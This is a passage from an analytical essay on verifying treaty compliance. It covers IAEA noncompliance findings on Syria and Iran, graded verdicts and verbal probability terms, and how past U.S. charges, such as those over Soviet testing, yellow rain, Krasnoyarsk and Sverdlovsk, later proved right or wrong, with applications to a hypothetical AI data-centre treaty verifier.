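Findlay's general argument provides a partial defence. He wants the Director General and the Board to be free to distinguish inadvertent, "technical" noncompliance from systematic, wilful violations. Goldschmidt himself accepts that inspectors found no sign of military involvement or a systematic policy of concealment in South Korea or Egypt. Iran had hidden much more over many years. The two countries therefore deserved a milder response than Iran, but that does not mean they had complied with their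 agreements.

Goldschmidt's proposal allows a milder response. The Board would treat any special report on a state as a report of noncompliance unless the Director General said otherwise. It would retroactively find South Korea and Egypt in noncompliance, but report them to the Security Council only for information, as it had done with Libya.

Libya's case suggests that such a report need not do the reported state much harm. The Security Council welcomed Libya's cooperation, the United States lifted sanctions, and in 2008 Libya took a seat on the Council. But Libya had given up an entire weapons programme, so other states might not expect the same treatment.

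Goldschmidt considers the risk that the Secretariat would respond to his rule by writing fewer special reports, since it could describe a violation more vaguely in its annual safeguards report, which the public does not see. He thinks the risk is very low, because a cover-up that later came to light would destroy the agency's credibility. ElBaradei's efforts to avoid a single word in 2003 suggest that the risk is greater. A Director General who expected a special report to lead automatically to the Security Council might well delay writing it.

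Even so, Goldschmidt has the better argument on findings of noncompliance. The Board can make the same finding in similar cases and still respond differently to South Korea, Egypt and Iran. Findlay's argument for flexibility is much stronger when the Board is choosing a response or when the facts are in doubt.

### Syria's destroyed building

The facts of the Syrian case were in doubt. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the country's eastern desert. The United States later said it had been a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. Syria said it was a military building with no nuclear purpose.

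Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. By then it had cleared the ruins and levelled the ground. Goldschmidt notes that Syria removed large containers shortly after the agency asked for access. The inspectors' samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israel's missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria also refused to let the inspectors return or visit three other sites that might have been connected.

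Goldschmidt argued in 2009 that this lack of cooperation was already enough for a finding under paragraph 19. He thought the Board should have given Syria 30 days to open the sites and then requested a special inspection. The Board did neither, although a finding based on Syria's refusal would not have required it to decide what the building was.

In May 2011 Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei, reported that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency based this assessment on the building's features before the bombing, the water supply available for cooling, the samples, and information from governments.

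Yousry Abushady, one of the agency's inspectors, disagreed with its conclusion. He was a nuclear engineer who knew the North Korean reactor that the Syrian building supposedly copied, and he argued that the building was too small and lacked the supporting structures such a reactor needs. Defenders of the conclusion replied that Syria had disguised the building, partly by putting much of it underground.

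Abushady's view deserved an answer, but a dissent alone is not a reason to reject a conclusion. Findlay mentions a similar disagreement over Iraq, where one expert rejected his colleagues' view that a site called Al-Atheer could have served as a complete nuclear weapons laboratory, and the majority turned out to be right. The problem in the Syrian case was that Amano's report gave the governors a single conclusion without the main technical objection to it or the agency's reply.

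On 9 June 2011 the Board voted 17 to six, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in noncompliance and report it to the Security Council. Abstentions did not count, so the resolution passed with the support of only half of the 34 governments taking part. It treated Syria's undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor as a fact, although Amano had called this only "very likely".

Supporters of the resolution thought the Board had to act on the agency's best assessment, because Syria had destroyed much of the evidence and demanding certainty would have rewarded it for doing so. Opponents were reluctant to base a formal finding on a probability. Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, also argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace.

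Russia and China argued, in effect, that M was small, because Israel had already destroyed the building and reporting Syria could not prevent anything there. They were partly right, but a report might still have put pressure on Syria to open the other three sites, and ignoring the case would have shown other states that they could bulldoze a suspicious site without consequences.

The risk to Syria was also modest, since Russia and China could veto sanctions. If "very likely" means about 90 per cent, it is well above the earlier invented example's 20 per cent threshold for a public finding but below its 98 per cent threshold for a military strike. The Board could therefore defend its decision to act, but it should have kept the words "very likely" in its resolution. The Security Council discussed the case that July and took no action.

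Fourteen years later, in September 2025, the agency reported that samples taken the previous year at one of the three other sites contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. Syria's new government, which had taken power after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, said it could not explain them but gave inspectors further access. The particles make it more likely that Syria had an undeclared nuclear programme. They strengthen the Board's finding but do not prove it, because they do not directly show what stood at Dair Alzour.

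### Iran's second finding

The first Iranian case never fully closed, although the Board ended its consideration of Iran's suspected weapons work after the agency gave its final assessment as part of the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant skills. It had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

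Inspectors later found uranium traces at sites Iran had not declared. In a May 2025 report, the agency concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It said it had no credible indications that such a programme was still running, but expressed serious concern about Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

On 12 June the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to three. The resolution relied on Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over the undeclared material and activities. Israel began its strikes the next day.

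A few days into the war, Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iran's foreign ministry complained that he had said so too late. His statement was consistent with the Board's finding, which required proof only that Iran had failed to cooperate. Grossi also told the Associated Press in 2025 that having enough enriched uranium for ten bombs did not mean Iran had a bomb.

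People outside the Board can easily miss these distinctions. Someone who hears that the IAEA has found Iran in noncompliance could reasonably assume that inspectors have caught it building a bomb. The Board could make this misunderstanding less likely by stating in each resolution what it has not found, as well as what it has.

After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. It later allowed some visits to undamaged sites, including its power reactor at Bushehr, but kept inspectors away from the bombed ones. In June 2026 the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. On 1 September Grossi reported that Iran still refused to engage, and eight days later the Board reported Iran to the Security Council.

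Accounts differ on which breach led to this report. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the noncompliance finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to allow access after the strikes. Reuters dates the finding to June 2025 and says it concerned the older uranium traces. The September resolution asked Grossi to send the Security Council the new resolution and the earlier ones, so it covered both disputes.

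Combining the disputes makes Iran's position harder to assess, because the war excuses at most its refusal to open the bombed sites. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the country's enemies had attacked its safeguarded facilities and then used the resulting disruption as a pretext for the resolution.

Iran's position is not entirely consistent even on the bombed sites. Its ambassador said safe access was impossible, but according to the Arms Control Association, President Masoud Pezeshkian later said Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Such an agreement might make the sites safer by ending the attacks. It would also give Iran something in return for inspections it must already allow under its safeguards agreement.

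Iran, Russia and China jointly objected that the report "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. The legal objection is weak because Article XII.C requires the Board to report noncompliance, which it had already found. If anything, the 15-month delay is harder to justify than the report. The complaint about politicisation has more substance, because four governments, including one that had bombed Iran, proposed the resolution. But the Statute gives the decision to governments, and Russia and China also made a political choice when they voted against the resolution.

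### What the Security Council did

The Security Council met the day after the Board's vote. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that Western members wanted to revive the committee that oversees UN sanctions on Iran. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused them of using the Council "to settle political scores with Tehran".

A week later, on 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor those sanctions. Eleven members voted for it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*), and Somalia and Pakistan abstained (The Times of Israel, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*).

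The sanctions had returned a year earlier through a procedure that required neither a Board report nor a new vote to impose them. Under the 2015 deal, if a party complained that Iran was not keeping its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

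The United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council* recounts that France, Germany and Britain complained in August 2025 and that the sanctions returned on 27 September. This "snapback" is nearly the opposite of Findlay's approach. It left nothing for a political majority to judge and set no standard of proof for the complaint, so a false accusation could have brought back the sanctions as easily as a true one.

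The snapback of UN sanctions was faster than the Board, but it did not remove politics from enforcement. Russia and China dispute its legality. In September 2026, a year after the sanctions returned, the committee supposed to oversee them had no chair, and the UN had not reappointed its panel of experts.

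## Graded verdicts and graded responses

The IAEA Director General judged it "very likely" that Syria had been building a reactor, but the Board stated this as fact when it found Syria in noncompliance in 2011. Supporters of graded verdicts would have kept the doubt in the finding and matched the response to the level of certainty. A verifier would choose from a scale such as "compliant", "ambiguous", "probable violation" and "violation", and each step up would allow a stronger measure.

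The main argument for a scale is that a yes-or-no verdict discards information. The invented verifier from the data centre case flags 90 per cent of violations and 5 per cent of compliant cases. Suppose it now grades those same flags as clear or ambiguous, and that 60 per cent of violations get a clear flag and 30 per cent an ambiguous one, compared with 1 per cent and 4 per cent of compliant cases.

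With the earlier prior of 5 per cent, 10,000 cases would produce 395 clear flags, 300 for real violations, and 530 ambiguous flags, 150 for real violations. The probability of a violation is therefore about 76 per cent after a clear flag and 28 per cent after an ambiguous one. A council told only "violation", without the grade, has to assign every flagged case the same 49 per cent probability of being a real violation.

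The grade matters because a private protest needs much less proof than sanctions. With the values in the earlier table, the best response to a 49 per cent chance of noncompliance is to publicly find the state noncompliant. A council that knew the grades would do better to impose sanctions after a clear flag and protest privately after an ambiguous one. Over the 10,000 cases, its expected net benefit would rise from about 13,250 units to about 23,700 without any new evidence.

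A council that understands graded verdicts cannot do worse by receiving them, since it can always ignore the grades. This holds only if the verifier does not start using "ambiguous" to avoid hard decisions and everyone knows what the words on the scale mean. Existing scales leave a lot of room for doubt about whether everyone does.

### Three scales

IAEA inspectors use the terms "discrepancy" and "anomaly" long before anyone mentions noncompliance. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency in a plant's records, or between those records and the state's reports or the inspectors' observations. It defines an anomaly as an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or that keeps the agency from concluding there was none. Refusing inspectors access is one example of an anomaly.

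A discrepancy becomes a possible anomaly when it involves at least one "significant quantity" of nuclear material, such as 8 kg of plutonium, which is roughly enough for a bomb. The grades therefore reflect how much material might be missing, not how likely diversion is. A large gap may come from a faulty scale, while the 60-gram gap in North Korea turned out to matter a great deal. Inspectors are expected to look further in either case, but neither finding obliges the Board to respond.

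American officials graded their confidence more directly during the Cold War. In a message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984), the Reagan administration judged Soviet conduct on seven issues. It called some of this conduct a violation without qualification and described the rest using "almost certainly", "probable" and "likely". *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987) updated the findings.

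| Issue | January 1984 | March 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Radar at Krasnoyarsk | "Almost certainly" a violation | Violation |
| SS-25, a second new type of long-range missile | "Probable violation" | Violation |
| Deployment of the banned SS-16 missile | "Probable violation" | "Probably violated" |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | "Likely violation" | "Likely violation", with new studies under way |

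One advantage of a scale is that officials could raise the finding on the radar as the Soviet Union kept building it without offering a credible explanation, and leave the finding on the SS-16 unchanged. A later section considers whether these findings proved right.

But nobody attached a probability to "likely" or "probable", so readers had to guess what they meant. In 1984 officials called the evidence on the SS-16 "somewhat ambiguous" and the evidence on the nuclear tests "ambiguous", which suggests that "likely" ranked below "probable". American intelligence agencies now use both words to mean 55 to 80 per cent.

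By 1987 the vocabulary had grown to include "potential violation", "ambiguous situation" and evidence "insufficient" to assess compliance. One finding combined several grades. Officials said they had too little evidence to assess fully whether the Soviet Union had tested air defence and missile defence equipment together. But they also said it had probably broken the ban on testing air defences against missiles, and that in several cases this "may be highly probable".

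The grades did not determine the response either. In 1984 Reagan promised to press all the concerns through diplomacy while the United States kept to its own obligations. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT I Interim Agreement and SALT II, which limited long-range missiles. The policy took full effect that November. He cited the continuing pattern of Soviet noncompliance as the main reason and did not tie the decision to the grade of any one finding.

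A grade of confidence also doesn't show how serious the conduct is. In 1987 Reagan found, without qualification, that the Soviet Union had committed a violation by letting radioactive debris from underground tests drift across borders. He accepted that the debris posed no calculable health risk and had no apparent military significance. He found only a "likely" violation of the 150-kiloton limit on tests, but tests above that limit could have let the Soviet Union develop more powerful weapons than the United States could under the same treaty. A council would need to know both how sure the verifier was and how much harm the violation could do.

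The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) has a simpler scale with two main categories. A "violation" is conduct that the United States has determined to be contrary to a state's treaty obligations. A "compliance concern" means the United States has reason to believe a state may not have complied but has not reached a determination because of factual or legal uncertainty. Officials use "adherence" instead of "compliance" for political promises that are not legally binding.

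Neither category has a defined probability, and both are only loosely linked to consequences. Violations "may give rise to international legal remedies", while the government tries to settle concerns through diplomacy where it can.

A weakness of the "ambiguous" verdict is that it combines factual and legal uncertainty. In the data centre case, engineers might not know what the machines were doing, or they might know exactly while the two governments disagree about whether fine-tuning an old model counts as training. Inspectors can help with the first problem but not with the second, which needs someone to interpret the treaty. A verifier that returns "ambiguous" should therefore say whether the uncertainty is factual or legal.

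The same document describes a graded response. In 2023 the United States responded to what it called Russia's violations of New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, by ceasing to meet some of its own obligations. It stopped sending twice-yearly data and certain notifications, and it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It kept to the treaty's central limits and offered to reverse these steps if Russia complied again. Washington expressed no doubt about the violations, so a mild response does not always mean the evidence is weak.

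### What readers understand by "likely"

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, learned in 1951 that even experts can interpret such words very differently. He and his colleagues had agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant a probability of about 65 per cent. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

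Controlled studies have since found the same problem on a larger scale. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues asked 924 people online to interpret the terms that American intelligence agencies use. Each term has an official range, such as 80 to 95 per cent for "very likely". One group saw the range in brackets beside the term, another could click to open a table of ranges, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the term, and a control group had no guidance.

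Only the brackets made a substantial difference. Readers who saw them matched the official range 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent in the control group. Defining the terms in an annex would therefore probably help little, because most readers would not look there.

The pattern seems to hold across languages. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the UN climate panel's probability terms in 24 countries and 17 languages. Ordinary readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. Adding numbers beside the words brought readers' answers closer to the intended meaning.

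Most of these readers were members of the public with nothing at stake. Government delegates have advisers and can ask the verifier what it meant, which should reduce honest misunderstanding, but they also have reasons to misread. An ally of the accused state could take "likely" to mean barely above 50 percent, and a rival of that state could take it to mean almost certain, without either contradicting the verdict. The experiments do not measure such motivated reading, though a printed number would make it harder.

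Drafters could also place the boundaries between grades at the action thresholds. If a treaty set a threshold of 20 per cent for a public finding and 50 per cent for sanctions, one grade could run from 20 to 50 per cent. A grade that ran from 40 to 60 per cent would span the sanctions threshold, so the council would argue about sanctions every time a verifier used it.

### From an ambiguous finding to a partial penalty

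Baker and colleagues propose a series of responses to ambiguous findings under an AI agreement. States could ask for clarification, open a focused investigation, carry out more intrusive checks, require precautionary pauses and impose partial penalties. No treaty has applied these steps to AI, so any account of how they would work in the data centre case is inference.

Clarification might begin with a request for the cooling plant's repair records. If those did not explain the excess electricity, a focused investigation could look at the weeks and machines involved, preferably using a different kind of evidence. Baker and colleagues think each of their six layers of checking could verify compliance by itself if states fully implemented it. Staff interviews or data passing between the chips might therefore settle a doubt that arose from the power readings.

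Examining the centre's logs and code could expose trade secrets, so it makes sense to try less intrusive checks first. But if a run might finish before the investigation does, the council might need to order a pause at the start, as in the earlier discussion of temporary measures.

Security features in the chips could in theory enforce a pause directly. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification mechanisms that can also be used for enforcement, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Without that safeguard, one government might be able to stop a rival's computers because of a single odd meter reading.

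Partial penalties are the most controversial step. Baker and colleagues want them to deter a state from building one large violation out of many ambiguous ones. Suppose an illegal training run would be worth 50 units to the host, and the council imposes a 100-unit penalty after every clear flag. A single large run has a 60 per cent chance of producing a clear flag, so the expected penalty of 60 units exceeds the gain. If the host instead splits the work among ten centres and each produces only an ambiguous flag, it avoids any penalty and gains the full 50 units. A 6-unit penalty for every ambiguous flag would total 60 units and remove the profit.

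Most of these penalties, however, would fall on compliant centres. In the 10,000 cases above, 380 of the 530 ambiguous flags were false. Each penalty is small, but a government would have good reason to resent being penalised for something it probably did not do. Requests for records and inspections are easier to defend at that level of proof, because a council can make them without treating the host as guilty.

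A council could also deal with the ten small runs by considering the flags together. If the host is either cheating at several centres or at none, and the verifier's errors are independent, a second ambiguous flag raises the probability of a violation from 28 to about 75 per cent, and a third raises it to about 96 per cent. The council could then impose sanctions for the whole scheme without having punished anyone for a single doubtful reading. This requires keeping the ambiguous verdicts on file, whereas a yes-or-no system might have recorded each as "no violation".

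Adding up flags can mislead the council because, as with the two verifiers earlier, the flags may share a single error. The council must also count the centres where the verifier found nothing. A host with 75 compliant centres would receive about three ambiguous flags by chance on average, so three flags out of 75 would be poor evidence of a scheme.

Reagan's 1987 findings show how easily a government can overuse this method. Officials combined the Krasnoyarsk radar with four weaker findings on missile defence, including one on which they had called the evidence insufficient. They said these activities together suggested that the Soviet Union might be preparing to defend its whole territory against missiles, which the treaty banned. The suspicion was reasonable, but they repeated it under each of the five findings and again as a separate sixth finding, so a hurried reader could have mistaken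 one inference for six.

### A third verdict for juries

For centuries, Scottish juries could return a middle verdict of "not proven" instead of "guilty" or "not guilty". It was an acquittal with the same legal effect as "not guilty".

*Scottish Jury Research* (2019), a study by Ormston, Chalmers and colleagues for the Scottish Government, tested what difference the "not proven" verdict made, using 969 participants and 64 mock juries. Each jury watched a film of either a rape trial or an assault trial and then deliberated. Only some juries could return "not proven". The researchers also varied whether juries had 12 or 15 members and whether they needed a simple majority or a unanimous verdict.

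Individual jurors were less likely to favour a guilty verdict when "not proven" was available. They disagreed about how it differed from "not guilty", and some treated it as a compromise to end a difficult discussion. Fewer convictions could mean fewer innocent people in prison or more guilty people free, and the study cannot show which, because a staged trial has no real culprit.

The Scottish Parliament voted to abolish the "not proven" verdict in September 2025. It also raised the majority needed to convict from eight of 15 jurors to ten, as a safeguard against wrongful convictions.

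The experiment is only weak evidence about governments. Jurors are strangers who decide one case, while delegates take instructions from their capitals and will face the same states again. A "not proven" verdict also ended the case, whereas an "ambiguous" treaty verdict could send inspectors back to the site. But a middle verdict with no consequences would give delegates an easy compromise, and those who want to end an awkward argument probably find compromise at least as attractive as jurors do, especially when their governments trade with both sides.

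### Cases nobody wants to decide

Spring and Dodge (2012) made a related complaint in *Annual Compliance Report*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They called the State Department's report that year "an exercise in ambiguity" with very few conclusive assessments. On Russia's biological research, for example, the department said it was unclear whether Russia had met its treaty obligations. According to Spring and Dodge, the department had not raised the matter with Moscow or in any international forum.

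They thought one plausible reason was a shortage of satellites, sensors and intelligence, in which case the uncertainty would be real. But their complaint points to a wider danger, that officials will use a middle verdict for cases nobody wants to decide. It lets them show that they noticed the problem without having to prove it, confront the other state or drop the charge.

The U.S. State Department's 2025 entry on Burma looks like a case of this. Officials found no support for concluding that Burma had violated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but they remained concerned about its lack of openness on past nuclear work. They had no new concerns or analysis, and referred readers to their 2011 and 2012 reports for details.

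The department had some reason to keep reporting the concern. Its contact with Burma's government fell sharply after the military coup of 2021, and dropping the concern would have wrongly implied that Burma had answered the questions. A lasting doubt can also describe the evidence accurately. But after more than a decade, a reader cannot easily tell whether officials are still investigating the case or merely repeating the concern each year.

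The usual remedy is to give every middle verdict a deadline and a set next step. After an "ambiguous" verdict on the data centre, the host might have 14 days to explain the excess electricity. If the explanation was inadequate, inspectors might have 30 days to visit and report. The council would then have to raise the verdict, lower it or close the case, and publish its reasons.

The default outcome when a deadline passes without a decision is very important. A default of "compliant" would let the host gain by stalling, while a default of "violation" would let the accuser gain by keeping the evidence unclear. It would be safer to start the next inspection automatically unless a large majority voted to stop it, as with challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

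Deadlines prevent neglect, but the evidence may still be inconclusive after the last step. The council should then be able to close the case as "unresolved", end any temporary measures and reopen the case only if new evidence appears. Otherwise an innocent host could face repeated inspections with no way to end them.

Removing the middle verdict would not guarantee action either. One of Spring and Dodge's own examples is the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, which Russia stopped implementing in 2007. They complain that the United States took four years to respond, though Russia's conduct was hardly ambiguous. The council would need a deadline for choosing its response as well as for reaching its verdict.

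### Accusations nobody can check

The opposite complaint is that a low grade makes it too easy to accuse a state. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the department's 2020 findings on nuclear testing for this reason. The department said Chinese activities "raise concern" about whether China was observing its testing moratorium, and that it could not rule out activities that broke the moratorium. It put the details in a classified annex.

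The charge concerned China's adherence to what Washington calls a "zero-yield" standard, which bans even very small nuclear explosions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* described it as the most significant of that year's findings. China called it groundless. The federation thought opponents of arms control were using such claims as evidence of cheating, although the department had published no proof.

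This objection is strong. A government can almost never rule out that a rival has done something in secret, so "cannot rule out" is true of both compliant and violating states. Nobody can refute such a statement, and because its likelihood ratio is close to one, it should not change anyone's mind. Yet a newspaper reader who sees China on a list of compliance concerns may well conclude that China has probably cheated. Secret evidence may be good, but other governments cannot assess it without seeing it.

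In February 2026 US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno made a much more specific accusation, that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used a technique called decoupling to muffle the seismic signal. According to Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026), Robert Floyd, the head of the international test-ban monitoring organisation, replied that its system had identified no event matching a nuclear test that day and that later analyses had not changed this finding.

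On 17 February, Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw said there was "very little possibility that it is anything but an explosion", as RFE/RL's *New START* reports. Six days later he told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which he called "a probable explosion". He said the signals were not typical of mining. China's ambassador called the accusation completely unfounded and a pretext for the United States to resume testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

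The monitoring organisation's answer does not clear China, because decoupling is meant to hide a test from seismic stations. But once Washington had given a date, a place and a magnitude, scientists elsewhere could compare the claim with their own records, which they could not do with the phrase "raise concern". A treaty could therefore require a government registering a low-grade concern to name at least one specific fact that the accused state and outside experts could examine.

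The episode also shows why terms such as "probable" need numerical definitions. In less than three weeks, American officials had described the same event as a nuclear test, as almost certainly an explosion and as a probable explosion. They may have become less sure, or they may have meant much the same thing each time. A "probable explosion" is a weaker claim than a probable nuclear test, since it leaves open what exploded. Without a defined scale, other governments could not tell how confident Washington was in its accusation.

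## How often disputed findings were right, and what the errors cost

American officials also accused the Soviet Union of illegal nuclear testing in the 1980s, and a measurement at the test site eventually showed who was right. Later evidence has settled, or nearly settled, five other well-known cases.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The United States had no instruments at the main Soviet test site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so it estimated yields from distant seismic readings. In 1984 the Reagan administration called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the treaty.

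Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that six government agencies split evenly that year on whether a violation was probable. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought it was, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie by keeping the charge.

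The dispute was over one number, the bias factor. Seismologists knew from American tests in Nevada how strong a signal a given yield produced there. But the rock deep under Nevada is hotter than the rock under Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and absorbs more of the signal, so the same bomb registers a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk. Analysts have to subtract this difference, the bias, before they convert magnitude into yield.

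A small error in the bias causes a large error in the estimated yield, because a tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude by only about 0.75. If the true bias is 0.4 and analysts subtract 0.2, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85, so a legal test of 100 kilotons looks like an illegal one of 185. These figures are illustrative, but Hafemeister says the value used in 1987 was much too low. The geophysicists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes had argued for a higher one.

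This kind of error pushes every reading up, so it does not average out, and ten apparent violations are hardly better evidence than one. Counting how many agencies took each side did not help either, since each agency's view depended on which estimate of the bias it accepted.

Bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, according to the Reagan Library document. An accuser therefore had to show that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit too often, by too much or on purpose. This allowance did not account for measurement error. Even with the right bias, a test of exactly 150 kilotons would be measured as above the limit about half the time, so a state that conducted ten such tests a year would seem to have broken the limit about five times.

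In September 1988 the Soviet Union let American technicians measure the yield of a nuclear test at Semipalatinsk with a system called CORRTEX. They lowered a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the yield without any assumption about the rock deep below. Seismologists could then compare that yield with the seismic magnitude of the same explosion. The result supported the higher bias, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990.

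The accusation was probably false, although measuring one test cannot prove that every earlier test was legal. Hafemeister thinks the 1987 process was politicised to relieve pressure on Washington to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. He worked for one of the agencies that had rejected the charge, so he is not a neutral witness on motives. If he is right, the accusation may have contributed to a missed chance of an earlier ban, but the administration had other reasons to keep testing.

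### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft dropping a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some. A university laboratory had found fungal poisons in a few samples, including a leaf from Cambodia. Washington accused the Soviet Union of supplying the weapons, and in 1984 it stated the violation without qualification.

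Other laboratories struggled to repeat the result, and the US Army's own chemists did not find the toxins in later samples. British and Australian scientists found that the yellow spots were full of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Thomas Seeley, an expert on bees, argued that the spots were bee droppings. In 1984 they went to Thailand, where a shower of bee droppings fell on them.

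The bees explain the spots better than they explain the illnesses, which may have had several causes. The US government has never formally withdrawn the charge, and a few researchers still think some attacks took place, but the physical evidence Haig announced has largely been discredited. The main harm was to American credibility, and the charge also helped those in Washington who wanted to build new chemical weapons.

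### Krasnoyarsk and Sverdlovsk

American satellites had photographed the radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, so nobody disputed that it existed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was deep in Siberia and faced across Soviet territory. The treaty exempted radars that track objects in space, and the Soviet Union claimed that this was the radar's purpose.

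Washington told Moscow that there would be no new agreements on strategic arms or missile defence until the Soviet Union corrected the violation in a way the United States could verify (Ford 2020, *Russian Arms Control Compliance*). The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in 1989 that the radar was "a clear violation", and by 1991 the Soviet Union had begun to dismantle it.

The accusation was correct, and the pressure probably helped. But the pressure also endangered an agreement that would remove thousands of warheads, over a radar that Hafemeister thinks had no military significance.

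The evidence on Sverdlovsk was much harder to obtain. Anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city in April 1979. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, which would suggest a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the security police removed hospital records. Meselson examined the Soviet account in the 1980s and found it plausible.

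President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The map, which his team published in 1994, showed that his earlier view had been wrong.

The map showed where the anthrax came from, but it did not by itself prove a violation, because the convention lets states keep small amounts of such agents for protective work. Russia provided the missing evidence by acknowledging that it had inherited an offensive biological weapons programme from the Soviet Union. The administration's 1984 finding on these weapons, which made both claims in one sentence, was therefore right about the programme and probably wrong about yellow rain.

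The convention still has no inspectors. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) told senators that his officials were trying to build the AI verification system that Trump wants for it, and to do so very soon. He did not explain how the system would produce findings or who would decide how to respond to them.

### When detection changes nothing

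Washington detected the Sverdlovsk leak within a year and complained about it for more than a decade, while the weapons programme continued. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, had argued in his 1961 article "After Detection – What?" that detection alone does not deter anyone, because a government will still cheat if it expects to gain more from the violation than it loses from other governments' reaction.

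Suppose an illegal programme is worth 20 units to a state and the penalty, if imposed, is 100. Inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations, but other governments punish only one in ten of those detected. The expected penalty is 9 units, so the state gains by cheating. Perfect detection would raise the expected penalty only to 10. If detection stayed at 90 per cent but governments punished half of the detected violations, the expected penalty would rise to 45 and the state would lose by cheating.

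Iklé expected democracies to find it difficult to respond to violations, because a government may have to spend more on weapons and admit that an agreement it recommended has failed. The accused state can also make the evidence less clear, which gives reluctant politicians a reason to wait. DiNanno similarly warned the senators that without "the political will to address non-compliance" arms control gives only an illusion of security.

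The argument is a good reason to agree on responses in advance, but it holds only if the detection is right. As the Pentagon's under secretary for policy for most of the 1980s, Iklé held a senior post in one of the three agencies that backed the mistaken charge about Soviet nuclear tests. A stronger will to punish would have made that mistake more harmful.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's secret nuclear programme was a violation that inspectors missed, at a time when hardly anyone disputed Iraq's compliance. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on several ways to enrich uranium, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

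Iraq's hidden nuclear program was discovered because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In June 1991 inspectors with new powers from the Security Council photographed trucks carrying large magnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. National intelligence services had not done much better than the International Atomic Energy Agency at detecting the program. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began, and inspectors later found more than 20.

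Estimates vary, but by many of them Iraq would have needed a few years to build a bomb. The harm from missing the violation was therefore mostly a danger that the world escaped by luck. IAEA members responded by agreeing on the wider inspection rights in the Additional Protocol.

### Iraq, 2002–03

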